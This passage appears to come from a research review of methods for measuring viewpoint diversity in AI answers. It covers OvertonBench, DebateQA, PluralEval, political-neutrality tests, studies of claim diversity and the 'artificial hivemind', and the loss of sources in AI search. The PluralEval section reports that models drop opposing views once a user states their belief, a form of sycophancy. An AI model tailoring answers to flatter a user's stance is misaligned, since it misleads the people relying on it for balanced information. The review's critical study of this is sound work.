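| Lowest model (Gemma 3-27B) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| One viewpoint per question | 0.169 | – |
| Largest viewpoint only | – | 0.524 |

The average answer covered about two in five viewpoints. Every model did better than a hypothetical model that covers a single viewpoint per question. Coverage rose considerably when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight answers satisfied its holders, which suggests that different models leave out different viewpoints. Even then, about three in ten remained uncovered.

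In the weighted results, an answer that represented only the most common view on each question would score 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, so the models often failed to satisfy the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

Most differences between models were small, and the ranking depended on the subject. o4-mini had the highest score on the political questions (0.36) but was significantly below average on the other questions. DeepSeek V3 had the opposite pattern. Calling one model the most pluralistic therefore makes little sense without naming the questions.

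*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) also objects that studies of coverage don't discuss which topics the models leave out or what follows from the omissions. Two models that each score 0.39 could omit entirely different views, and one might consistently leave out the same people's views. A list of the missing viewpoints would be more useful to readers and developers than the score alone.

### Tiny groups and a strict threshold

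The groups that represent viewpoints in OvertonBench can be very small, because only about 60 people answered each question. On gay conversion therapy, the published shares imply that 61 people formed 13 groups, 11 of them with one member. In the unweighted score, the rating of one such person counts as much as the average rating of dozens of people in a larger group. The benchmark also has no separate step to check whether a view is reasonable, although its choice of questions limits the risk of false balance.

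A single person can noticeably change an unweighted score. A poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues gives the example of a question about carbon emissions, with groups of 49, 3 and 8 people. The answer from o4-mini satisfied the group of 49, and the answer from Llama 4 Maverick satisfied the group of three. Both models have an unweighted score of 0.33, but their weighted scores are 0.82 and 0.05 respectively. The full results include a fourth group, which apparently had one member. Adding that person to the example lowers both unweighted scores to 0.25 but barely changes the weighted ones.

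The threshold of 4 may also be too strict for balanced answers. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate answers about 20 political issues, including some from 2026 models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When an answer argued only for the reader's own side, average approval was about 0.75 on a 0-to-1 scale, equivalent to 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. When the answer had one paragraph for each side, approval was slightly below that threshold, at 0.68 among people on the more conservative side and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side.

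Approval isn't the same as feeling represented, but the researchers also asked whether answers were fair, whether they were biased and whether they included the reader's view, and the ratings correlated strongly. If OvertonBench's ratings are similarly correlated, they partly measure whether people like an answer. Some groups would then rate a balanced answer below 4 even if it stated their view accurately, and a perfect score of 1.0 would be almost impossible.

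Stray and colleagues also object that the OvertonScore always improves as an answer adds perspectives, although longer answers are harder to read and one group's view may put off another group. The objection is true of the formula, which has no penalty for length, but not necessarily of the benchmark, because an extra paragraph could lower another group's average rating below 4 and reduce the score.

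Comparing models with human writers would make the score of 0.39 easier to interpret. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Majer et al., 2026) does this for book reviews, comparing the perspectives in models' output with those in equally large samples of human reviews. For OvertonBench, researchers could ask skilled journalists to answer the same questions at the same length. If the journalists also scored about 0.4, the low scores would be due more to short texts or strict raters than to language models.

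### Can a language model replace the human raters?

Surveys are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They gave it a participant's written opinion and examples of that person's ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions on the political questions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from simply averaging the person's other ratings.

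When the scores are used to rank whole models, the researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, where 1 means an identical ranking. This probably overstates how well the judge works by itself, because they replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, so most of each ranking already matched the human one. In their published scores for all eight models, the rank correlation between the judge and the humans is only 0.26.

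Much of the disagreement is about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came first according to the judge but seventh according to people. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68. The models' scores are close together, so small errors easily change their order. The judge might still help a developer discard the weakest of many versions of a model, which is one use the researchers propose. But it cannot replace a survey on a new question, because it needs participants' opinions and ratings as input.

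The judge also produced the newest OvertonBench scores, which cover three models on the political questions. xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.348, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of the 11 models tested. o4-mini remained first with 0.362. Gemini 3 Pro was about 0.10 below the middle of the ranking, but the judge's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was off by just as much. These scores provide no evidence that newer models cover more viewpoints, though the newest model tested dates from November 2025.

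### Lists from documents and discussions

The DebateQA dataset (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes its viewpoints from retrieved documents instead of a survey. The researchers collected 2,941 debatable questions and searched for three to five documents on each, accepting only web domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu, .gov and .org. GPT-4 extracted the points of view and expanded each into a "partial answer". Three people then checked the partial answers, and the researchers removed 767 that at least two of the checkers had judged substandard.

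DebateQA doesn't count viewpoints. It gives a small language model the answer under test, asks it to restate the answer, and calculates how well it predicts each partial answer. The measure of this is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. The perspective diversity score is the sum:

$$\text{P.D.} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{PPL}(PA_i \mid A)$$

*A* is the answer, *PAᵢ* is partial answer *i*, and PPL is perplexity. If an answer discusses a viewpoint, the corresponding partial answer should be easier to predict, so a lower score is better. With two partial answers, perplexities of 10 and 20 add up to a score of 30. An answer that lowered the second perplexity to 10 would score 20.

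The score had a rank correlation of 0.825 with human rankings of 500 answers, higher than that of a rating method that used the much larger GPT-4o. But the score has no threshold, so it can't show how many viewpoints an answer includes. It is also a sum, which tends to make it worse for questions with more partial answers, so only results for the same questions are comparable.

The quality of the lists is another concern. For the question of whether birth order influences personality, DebateQA has three partial answers:

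- Birth order has no meaningful, lasting effect on the main personality traits.
- Firstborns score higher on intelligence and intellect.
- Birth order has no effect on extraversion, emotional stability, agreeableness or conscientiousness.

The third largely repeats the first, and someone could accept all three without contradiction. They are closer to a summary of research findings than to three rival viewpoints.

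DebateQA also checks whether an answer acknowledges that people disagree. The 12 models tested were generally good at this but varied much more in how fully they covered the perspectives. An answer can say that a subject is controversial and still explain only one side. Retrieving documents before answering improved the results of closed commercial models but did not help every model. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

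*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, which builds its lists of viewpoints from about 1,200 threads in Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. The method splits each comment into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group as a viewpoint. A language model then judges which of these viewpoints an answer expresses.

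PluralEval reports both coverage, which it calls recall, and precision, which is the share of the opinions in an answer that match something on the list. Suppose the list has eight viewpoints and an answer gives ten opinions, six of which each match a different viewpoint on the list. Coverage is 6/8, or 0.75, and precision is 6/10, or 0.60. Precision matters because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, an answer can look diverse while including views that the relevant population doesn't support. But an answer also loses precision if it includes a valid argument that never came up on Reddit.

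The main finding was that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user revealed their own belief, because the answers left out opposing views. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. The researchers asked for a set number of different opinions, such as ten, so the results show what models can list on request. An answer to an ordinary question might contain fewer viewpoints.

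Peer reviewers criticised the lack of evidence that people would see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know all the possible viewpoints to judge this. In their check of the automated judge on 100 pairs of texts, it agreed with human raters 80% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge had counted a subtly different opinion on the same topic as a match, so the coverage scores are probably too high. The researchers also agreed to treat their results as specific to Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male.

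*PERSPECTRA* tests whether models can recognise viewpoints in a text, a skill that automated judges need. It combines the structure of Kialo's debates with the language of Reddit and contains 3,810 arguments for 762 stances on 100 controversial topics. Each stance therefore appears in about five versions, which a model that understands the arguments should recognise as the same point.

In *PERSPECTRA*, leading models often overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread concessions. In a sentence such as "Rent control helps current tenants, but the city should still reject it", a model acting as a judge might mistake the concession for support. Both errors could make an answer seem more diverse than it is. *PERSPECTRA* does not measure how many viewpoints models include when they answer users' questions, so its results are better evidence of how reliable judges are than of the range of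 views readers see.

### Why neutrality is a different target

A neutral answer doesn't favour a side, and an answer with high coverage includes many viewpoints. An answer can have one quality without the other, as shown by some invented answers about rent control, scored against a list of four viewpoints.

| Answer | Viewpoints covered | Favours a side |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss the subject | 0 of 4 | No |
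| Gives one argument for and one against, equally well | 2 of 4 | No |
| Explains all four, with the warmest words for one | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Makes only the case for tenants | 1 of 4 | Yes |

AI companies have concentrated on neutrality. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, gives a model pairs of prompts from opposing political positions. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that the law weakens it. An automated grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives, and whether the model refuses to answer.

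The first of these measures, even-handedness, compares two answers, so a pair can get full marks even if each answer presents only one view. The check for opposing perspectives comes closer to measuring coverage, but acknowledging one familiar counterargument is much easier than covering a list of viewpoints.

Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These are far higher than any OvertonScore, but the two scales measure different things. The choice of grader matters here too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that, as a grader, Claude gives more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers have comparable substance and presentation. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition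 of political bias.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic phrased from five political angles. The GPT-5 thinking model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, refusing to answer without good reason, and "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate.

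Of these faults, asymmetric coverage is the closest to viewpoint coverage, and it was one of the three most common. But the grader works from general instructions, not from a list of viewpoints for each question, so it could easily miss a view that is absent from both the answer and the grader's own training. OpenAI found that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, though this partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The test excludes answers that use web search, so it provides no evidence about which viewpoints are lost when a model selects sources.

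Neutrality and coverage may conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with people's judgements, from an earlier study, of whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. The researchers suggest that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views, whereas an answer with several distinct views may seem biased.

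The evidence for such a trade-off is weak because it comes from only seven models and 15 questions. With seven data points, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are consistent with a strong conflict, no relationship or a moderate positive one. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people who felt that an answer included their view also tended to consider it fair, which suggests that the two aims are often compatible.

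Stray and colleagues define neutrality by approval. They rule out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining answers, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Answers with one paragraph for each side met this standard on 60% of the issues, far more often than any model's default answer. Default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's got almost equal approval from both sides overall but were less popular. Two well-written paragraphs can therefore be the most neutral answer available by this definition, even though OvertonBench found an average of 9.6 viewpoints on its political questions.

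## How can the range across many answers and models be measured?

OvertonBench scored one answer from each model to each question. Scoring single answers can't show what a thousand people who ask the same question learn collectively.

Suppose a question has four viewpoints. One model explains a single viewpoint, picked at random each time, while another explains the same three to everyone. In a single answer, the first model's viewpoint coverage is 0.25 and the second's is 0.75. If researchers pool *k* answers, the first model's expected coverage is

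$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k$$

The first model's pooled coverage passes 0.75 at the fifth answer and keeps rising, while the second model's stays at 0.75 however often people ask. The second model is better for an individual reader, since hardly anyone asks the same question five times, but the first keeps all four viewpoints available across the population of readers. Researchers therefore need to measure both the coverage of the average answer and the coverage of all the answers combined.

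Researchers can list viewpoints in advance for a few dozen questions, but this is slow for hundreds of topics. They can instead derive the categories from the answers by collecting everything a model writes on a topic and counting the different points in that text.

### From answers to claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, did this on a large scale, in a study they revised in August 2026. Their concern is knowledge collapse. If most people get their information from models that produce much the same claims, less common knowledge could fall out of use until people forget it. To estimate the risk, the researchers imitated many people asking one model about the same topic in different ways, and measured the variation in the resulting claims about the world. They call this variation epistemic diversity. The method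 has six steps:

1. They took writing requests that real ChatGPT users had made, removed fiction, outlines and requests for references, and drew 200 at random. Each became a template with a gap for the topic.
2. They put each topic into all 200 templates and had each model answer them.
3. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, split the answers into single claims, three sentences at a time.
4. Software grouped claims with the same meaning. It compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones and put two claims together if each followed from the other, which is called mutual entailment.
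5. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims from the size of each group.
6. They estimated how complete each sample was and cut the samples down until they were equally complete.

Mutual entailment is a much stricter test than similarity. Wright and colleagues give the example of two sentences about the mathematician Claude Shannon that score 0.94 for similarity, on a scale where 1 is identical, even though one calls him the father of information theory and the other denies it. Entailment must also hold in both directions. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" implies that it fell in 1989, but not the reverse, so the two claims go into separate groups. This makes the groups very narrow, so an effective number of 2,000 means little except in comparison with another number from the same method.

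The grouping is imperfect. A language model rated the groups 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion, but classified about 14% of the ungrouped claims it checked as belonging in an existing group. Each of these errors makes a common claim look rare and inflates the score. This would distort the ranking only if it happened more often with some models than others, for instance because their phrasing is more unusual.

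### How complete is the sample?

Giving every model the same 200 prompts can make for an unfair comparison, because 200 answers may capture most of the viewpoints a repetitive model would express on a topic but only a small part of a varied model's range. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare habitats. A sample of a hundred insects may include nearly every insect species in a wheat field but will miss many of those in a rainforest.

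Sample coverage estimates how much of the whole output a sample has captured. Wright and colleagues use a formula that Chao and Jost published in 2012:

$$V = 1-\frac{f_1}{n}\times\frac{(n-1)f_1}{2f_2+(n-1)f_1}$$

Here *n* is the number of claims in the sample, *f*₁ is the number of groups with exactly one claim, and *f*₂ is the number with exactly two. The result estimates the chance that the next claim would belong to a group already in the sample. If many groups have only one claim, there are probably many more groups that haven't appeared in the sample at all.

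Take two invented models, P and Q, with 100 claims each. P's sample has five groups of one and five groups of two. Q's has 20 groups of one and ten groups of two. The formula gives

$$V_P = 1-0.05\times\frac{495}{505}\approx 0.95 \qquad\qquad V_Q = 1-0.20\times\frac{1980}{2000}\approx 0.80$$

The table below compares the samples, assuming all the remaining claims come in groups of five. The middle column shows the expected result of removing claims at random from P's sample until its coverage is also 0.80.

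| | P, full sample | P, cut to equal coverage | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | about 42 | 100 |
| Different claims | 27 | 21 | 42 |
| Sample coverage | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Effective number | 23.8 | 19.0 | 33.1 |

In the uncorrected samples, Q looks 1.4 times as diverse as P. But P's sample covers nearly all of its output, while Q's misses about a fifth, so further answers would raise Q's score more than P's. At equal coverage, Q is 1.7 times as diverse. The samples were already the same size, so matching them by size would still have given a ratio of 1.4.

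Sample coverage is easy to confuse with viewpoint coverage, but one can be high while the other is low. If a model repeats one argument in every answer, its sample coverage is close to 1, because more answers would add no new arguments, and its viewpoint coverage is close to 0.

With 200 answers per topic, sample coverage ranged from about 20% to 80% across the models that Wright and colleagues tested, so the correction was necessary. But it cuts every sample to the lowest coverage on a topic, which discards much of the data from the more repetitive models. The scores rank the models but don't estimate the full range of what each could write.

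### What 70 million claims showed

The study covered 27 models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT families. The 155 topics included free speech, nuclear weapons, K-pop, and events and public figures from 12 countries. The models produced about 1.7 million answers, which the researchers split into 69.5 million claims, or roughly 41 per answer.

Diversity generally rose from one generation of models to the next, but it hardly changed in the Qwen family and fell among the largest Llama models. The biggest increases came in 2025 with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier.

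GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, 2,621, but 40 web pages from a Google search scored 3,110. GPT-5's score was therefore about 16% lower. The researchers describe GPT-5 as at least 18.6% less diverse than search, but that percentage is how much higher search scored.

Models scored higher with retrieval, averaging about 940 when they answered from memory and about 1,600 when they also received passages from the first 20 web pages. However, the researchers shuffled the relevant passages so that different prompts would draw on different ones. A commercial product that gives the same top passages to everyone who asks about a topic might gain much less from retrieval.

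Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 219 points higher and large ones about 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and therefore produce the most likely claims. Smaller models may also score higher because they make more mistakes. None of the six steps checks whether a claim is true, so if a model invents a different birthplace for Bob Dylan in each answer, every one counts towards its diversity score.

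In a talk about the research, PyCon DE's *Tracking Knowledge Diversity in LLM-Generated Responses*, Sarah Masud said more cautiously that size is a poor guide to diversity. Her reading seems safer because the evidence about size comes from only three of the four model families. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of GPT-5, the most diverse model in the study.

The benefits of retrieval also varied by country. Topics connected with the United States gained more than most, probably because the researchers ran their searches from there. Retrieval tended to improve the answers more when the search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across 12 countries and the general topics.

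Wright and colleagues then matched the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in each country's main language. For five of the eight countries they compared, the models reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones. The models did not reflect the local-language articles significantly more for any country. The models had written in English, which may explain part of the gap. Someone who asks in Korean about the Gwangju uprising might get more of what Korean Wikipedia contains.

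### Is 40 web pages a fair comparison?

The 40 pages came from many authors, while each set of 200 answers came from one model. The result therefore shows that one model can be narrower than many authors together, which is the relevant comparison if the worry is that one model will replace them. It doesn't show that models are narrower than individual people, because a historian who wrote 200 short texts about the Berlin Wall would also repeat herself and might well score below 3,110.

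The amounts of text also differed. The researchers limited answers to 2,100 tokens (pieces of words), close to the length of the median web page. But some very long pages raised the average to 12,836 tokens. Forty average pages therefore contain about 513,000 tokens, while 200 answers contain at most 420,000.

Sampling to equal coverage would normally correct for this. But the web pages had a sample coverage of less than 20%, usually lower than every model's, and the researchers did not reduce the web samples further. With samples this incomplete, the score depends heavily on how many pages the researchers collect. Their regression implies a score of roughly 2,300 for 20 pages, so GPT-5 was less diverse than 40 pages but apparently more diverse than 20.

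Wright and colleagues argue that the low coverage makes their estimate for search a lower bound. This is true of what the web contains, but not necessarily of what people read, because few searchers open 40 pages. To measure what a single reader sees, researchers would need to compare one answer with the two or three pages that a typical searcher opens. GPT-5 might do considerably better on that test, because one long answer can combine claims from many sources.

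### From varied claims to varied viewpoints

A high effective number of claims doesn't guarantee a wide range of viewpoints. Many of the claims in the study are undisputed facts. The most common ones about democracy and free speech were definitions, and those about the Berlin Wall and K-pop were basic descriptions. A model could add hundreds of details about the wall's height, cost and guard towers without mentioning any disagreement over why it fell.

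Effective number and viewpoint coverage can rank two models in opposite orders. Imagine that one model makes 40 different claims about rent control equally often, all of them in favour, and another makes eight, also equally often, with two for each of four viewpoints. The first has an effective number of 40 and a viewpoint coverage of 0.25, while the second has an effective number of 8 and a viewpoint coverage of 1.

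Researchers could close this gap by assigning each group of claims to a viewpoint, or to none, and recalculating the effective number from the viewpoints' shares. They would need to label only the groups, not all 70 million claims. Until then, the study by Wright and colleagues is good evidence about the variety of information in models' answers but only indirect evidence about the variety of viewpoints.

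Labels would also help with a problem that an audience member raised at Masud's talk. A model that supports gay people in one answer and is homophobic in the next would count as diverse, although few people would want that kind of diversity. Masud replied that researchers could label groups of claims, for example as hateful, and give those groups less weight.

### Do different models give the same answers?

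In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition instead of counting claims. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. Software converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

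When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto, which is less surprising because they share a developer.

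Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would come from a single model if every model had its own distinctive style and ideas. They conclude that asking several models may not give users real variety.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers have no suitable baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, even if their ideas have nothing in common. The similarity of about 0.11 between answers to two unrelated requests is therefore a poor baseline, though it makes 0.8 look extreme.

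To measure this effect, the critics took answers shared by Jiang and colleagues and paired those that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the critics identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, despite a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models therefore do repeat ideas, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

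The critics also checked the study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In the answers they obtained from the original study, the shares were about 90% and 3%. This pattern is one dominant idea with a long tail of rare ones, rather than two main clusters, and it still suggests little variety.

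The effective number of metaphors in the new answers was 6.2, but some of those answers listed several. Among answers that chose a single metaphor, it was 1.9. Before calculating a score, researchers need to decide how to treat answers that list several metaphors.

Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also produce many rivers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing service but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The finding about eight models is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If the models were interchangeable, about 22 of them would appear among any 50 answers, so eight suggests that the models overlap somewhat but are far from interchangeable.

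### Why the two approaches disagree

Wright and colleagues found that models had become more varied and differed considerably from one another, while Jiang and colleagues found similar answers almost everywhere. The findings differ partly because the two studies measured different things. When Wright and colleagues applied the similarity measure to the answers in their own study, the effects of retrieval and model size disappeared, along with most of the improvement over time. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, average similarity fell by 0.2, a change that is hard to interpret, while the effective number of claims rose more than fivefold. Search was more diverse than the models by both measures.

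An experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues also shows that rewording a prompt can make answers look much more varied, when measured by embeddings, than their ideas are. When models were asked to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread across nearly three times as many dimensions, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The share of answers expressing the most common idea did fall, from 48% to about 35% of those the researchers could classify.

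The prompts differed as well. Jiang and colleagues repeated identical requests, so any variety had to come from the model. Wright and colleagues used 200 different requests, which add some variety themselves, since a 1,000-word essay will contain different claims from an explanation for a five-year-old. Many of the requests in *Artificial Hivemind* were for short creative texts, where one popular idea can fill the whole answer.

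The study of claims also has a baseline problem when it compares models. Wright and colleagues compared the most diverse model in each family and found a high Jensen-Shannon divergence between their claims, which they take as a sign that asking several models may increase diversity. But two samples from the same model would also diverge, because many rare claims would appear in only one of them. Without that divergence as a baseline, the study may make models look more different than they are, whereas the comparison with unrelated requests made them look more alike.

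Both findings can be true. Models may begin an essay on democracy with the same definition and three arguments, then illustrate them with different details. Embeddings mostly capture what the essays share, while a count of fine-grained claims gives more weight to the details. The shared arguments probably matter more than the details for viewpoint diversity, so the growing number of claims is weaker evidence of progress than it seems.

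### What models leave out until users ask

A model may be able to produce answers that it rarely gives. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) distinguish between accessible diversity, which people get from ordinary prompts, and latent diversity, which appears under deliberate probing. To measure latent diversity, they repeatedly asked the model for a new answer and told it to exclude all the previous ones.

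The researchers define coverage as the share of valid answers that a model gives. It works like viewpoint coverage, but the list contains valid answers instead of viewpoints. In one test, ten models wrote about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist or physicist. In another, the models proved mathematical statements. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but the models in the researchers' main example gave only Euclid's in ten attempts.

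In ten ordinary answers about a profession, models named an average of 1.9 to 4 different people. For physicists, they named Einstein most often. Together, the models named between 2% and 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession. The low end exaggerates the lack of variety, because the lists are long and include many obscure people, and a story about one physicist can add only one name. As with the metaphors, it would help to know how many different people a human group would name.

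Comparing ordinary prompts with probing doesn't require a human baseline. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was 1% of latent diversity. Users could recover some of the missing answers by asking follow-up questions or requesting several answers at once. Raising the randomness of the output did not help much.

Probing also produced errors. In 22% of rounds, models failed to add a new valid name, mostly because they repeated one they had been told to exclude. For one model, Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar count only valid answers because counting every different answer would have treated some of these mistakes as diversity.

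Comparing the viewpoints a model gives by default with those it gives when asked for alternatives helps show why some are missing. If a model explains four viewpoints on rent control when asked for alternatives but only two by default, its developer could change the default. If the other two never appear, the model may not know them, and retrieval is a more promising remedy. Most readers will get only the default answer because they can't know there is more to ask for.

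### Does variety between models protect knowledge?

Even if every model gives a narrow range of answers, people might still encounter a wide range of ideas, as long as that range differs between models. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar found that different models favoured different valid answers. Variety across models could become more important as models learn from text that other models wrote.

Hodel and West tested this with small language models. They divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or 16 copies of the same model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round of training. After each of 10 rounds, they measured how well the models predicted a fixed set of real text.

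A single model trained on all the text did best at first. But it got worse quickly as it trained on its own output, and over all ten rounds a group of four did best. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text to learn from, but it improved over time. The more rounds there were, the more models it took to get the best overall result.

Hodel and West suggest that models with different training can correct one another's errors, because text that is useless for training the model that wrote it may still be useful for training another. The pattern held when they replaced 10% of the generated text with real text in each round. With larger models and more data, the single model deteriorated faster, and 16 models did best over ten rounds.

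This supports the case for variety, but the experiment's conditions were very different from those in today's AI industry. The models had at most about 350 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), whereas leading models probably have trillions. Companies also filter their training data and add new human writing. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, which may suffer when rare ideas disappear but doesn't show which ideas were lost.

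The researchers treated four models as an effective number of four because each had learned from different text. Four commercial chatbots that learned from much the same web pages might differ far less. To apply the result to real products, regulators or researchers would need to measure how similar the models' answers are instead of counting companies. Hodel and West propose monitoring this similarity, along with more openness about training data and subsidies for specialised models that serve minority communities.

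Wright and colleagues emphasise the sources that models retrieve, which increased diversity in their study by bringing in text from many web pages. If language models come to write most of those pages, retrieval could give models back the claims they already commonly make, and the web would also become a less useful standard of comparison.

### Models in current use without a score

The newest model Wright and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and they tested no version of Claude or Gemini. They therefore did not measure the effective number of claims for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026. Diversity rose so sharply between GPT-4o and GPT-5 that the older scores are a poor guide to the scores of these newer models.

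Schaeffer and colleagues tested some models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only on metaphors. Across their 15 models and 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original *Artificial Hivemind* result. By the time the researchers tested a slightly different prompt, providers had withdrawn two of the 15 models.

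## At which step between sources and answer do viewpoints drop out?

If an AI answer covers three of eight viewpoints, the other five could have dropped out at several steps. The search may not have found them, or it may have found them and the model left them out. The fix depends on the step, because changing how the model writes the answer can't restore a viewpoint that the search never found.

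Views can drop out at every step. The most detailed evidence comes from an audit of Reddit's AI search, which traced most of the variation between answers to retrieval and found that the system then favoured comments that were already popular. Laboratory tests show that good retrieval isn't enough, because extra facts in the sources don't always reach the answer. Most of this research tracks sources, comments or facts, so it provides partly indirect evidence about viewpoints.

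### Following a view from search to citation

Suppose researchers have a reference set of eight viewpoints on rent control and can see everything a system does. They could check which viewpoints remain after each of four steps. These figures are invented.

| Step | What to check | Views left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | All the documents the search found | 7 of 8 | 88% |
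| Selection | The passages the model receives | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Writing | The answer | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Citation | The views in the answer that have a source attached | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Two views drop out at selection and two at writing, but the loss at writing is a larger share of the views still present. Multiplying the shares kept at each of the four steps gives 25%, the share of the reference set that remains at the end. This calculation works only for views that came from the documents, so researchers should count any view the model adds from memory separately, or it will hide a loss. A view that loses only its citation still appears in the answer, but readers can't check who holds it.

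A developer can fill in the whole table, but outsiders usually see only the answer and its citations. Even a company's own tests may miss the first row. *Re:CAP* (2026) notes that popular evaluation tools check whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text and whether that text is relevant, so an answer can pass both checks even if the search missed half the debate.

Martinez suggests a removal test for the writing step, in which researchers ask the model the same question with and without a given source and see which facts and phrases in the answer change. This would show whether the model used the source, but researchers would need to control what the model reads.

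### How much do the sources overlap?

Outside audits mostly compare lists of visible sources. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of sources that two lists share divided by the number of different sources in the two lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one engine returns pages 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another returns pages 3, 4, 5 and 6, half of each list appears in the other. The overlap is only 0.33, because the engines share two of the six different pages.

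The overlap between search results and AI citations can look very different depending on the denominator. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared 14,443 top-five Google results for medical questions with 23,657 citations in AI Overviews and found 6,412 in common. The overviews therefore cited 44% of the top-five results, but only 27% of their citations were among those results. The Jaccard overlap, which divides by the union of the two sets, is 0.20.

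Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google and to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They compared Google's organic results (the unpaid links), its AI Overviews and Gemini's sources for the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources.

| Average Jaccard overlap | All queries | Debate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Organic results and AI Overviews | 0.18 | 0.24 |
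| Organic results and Gemini | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.10 |

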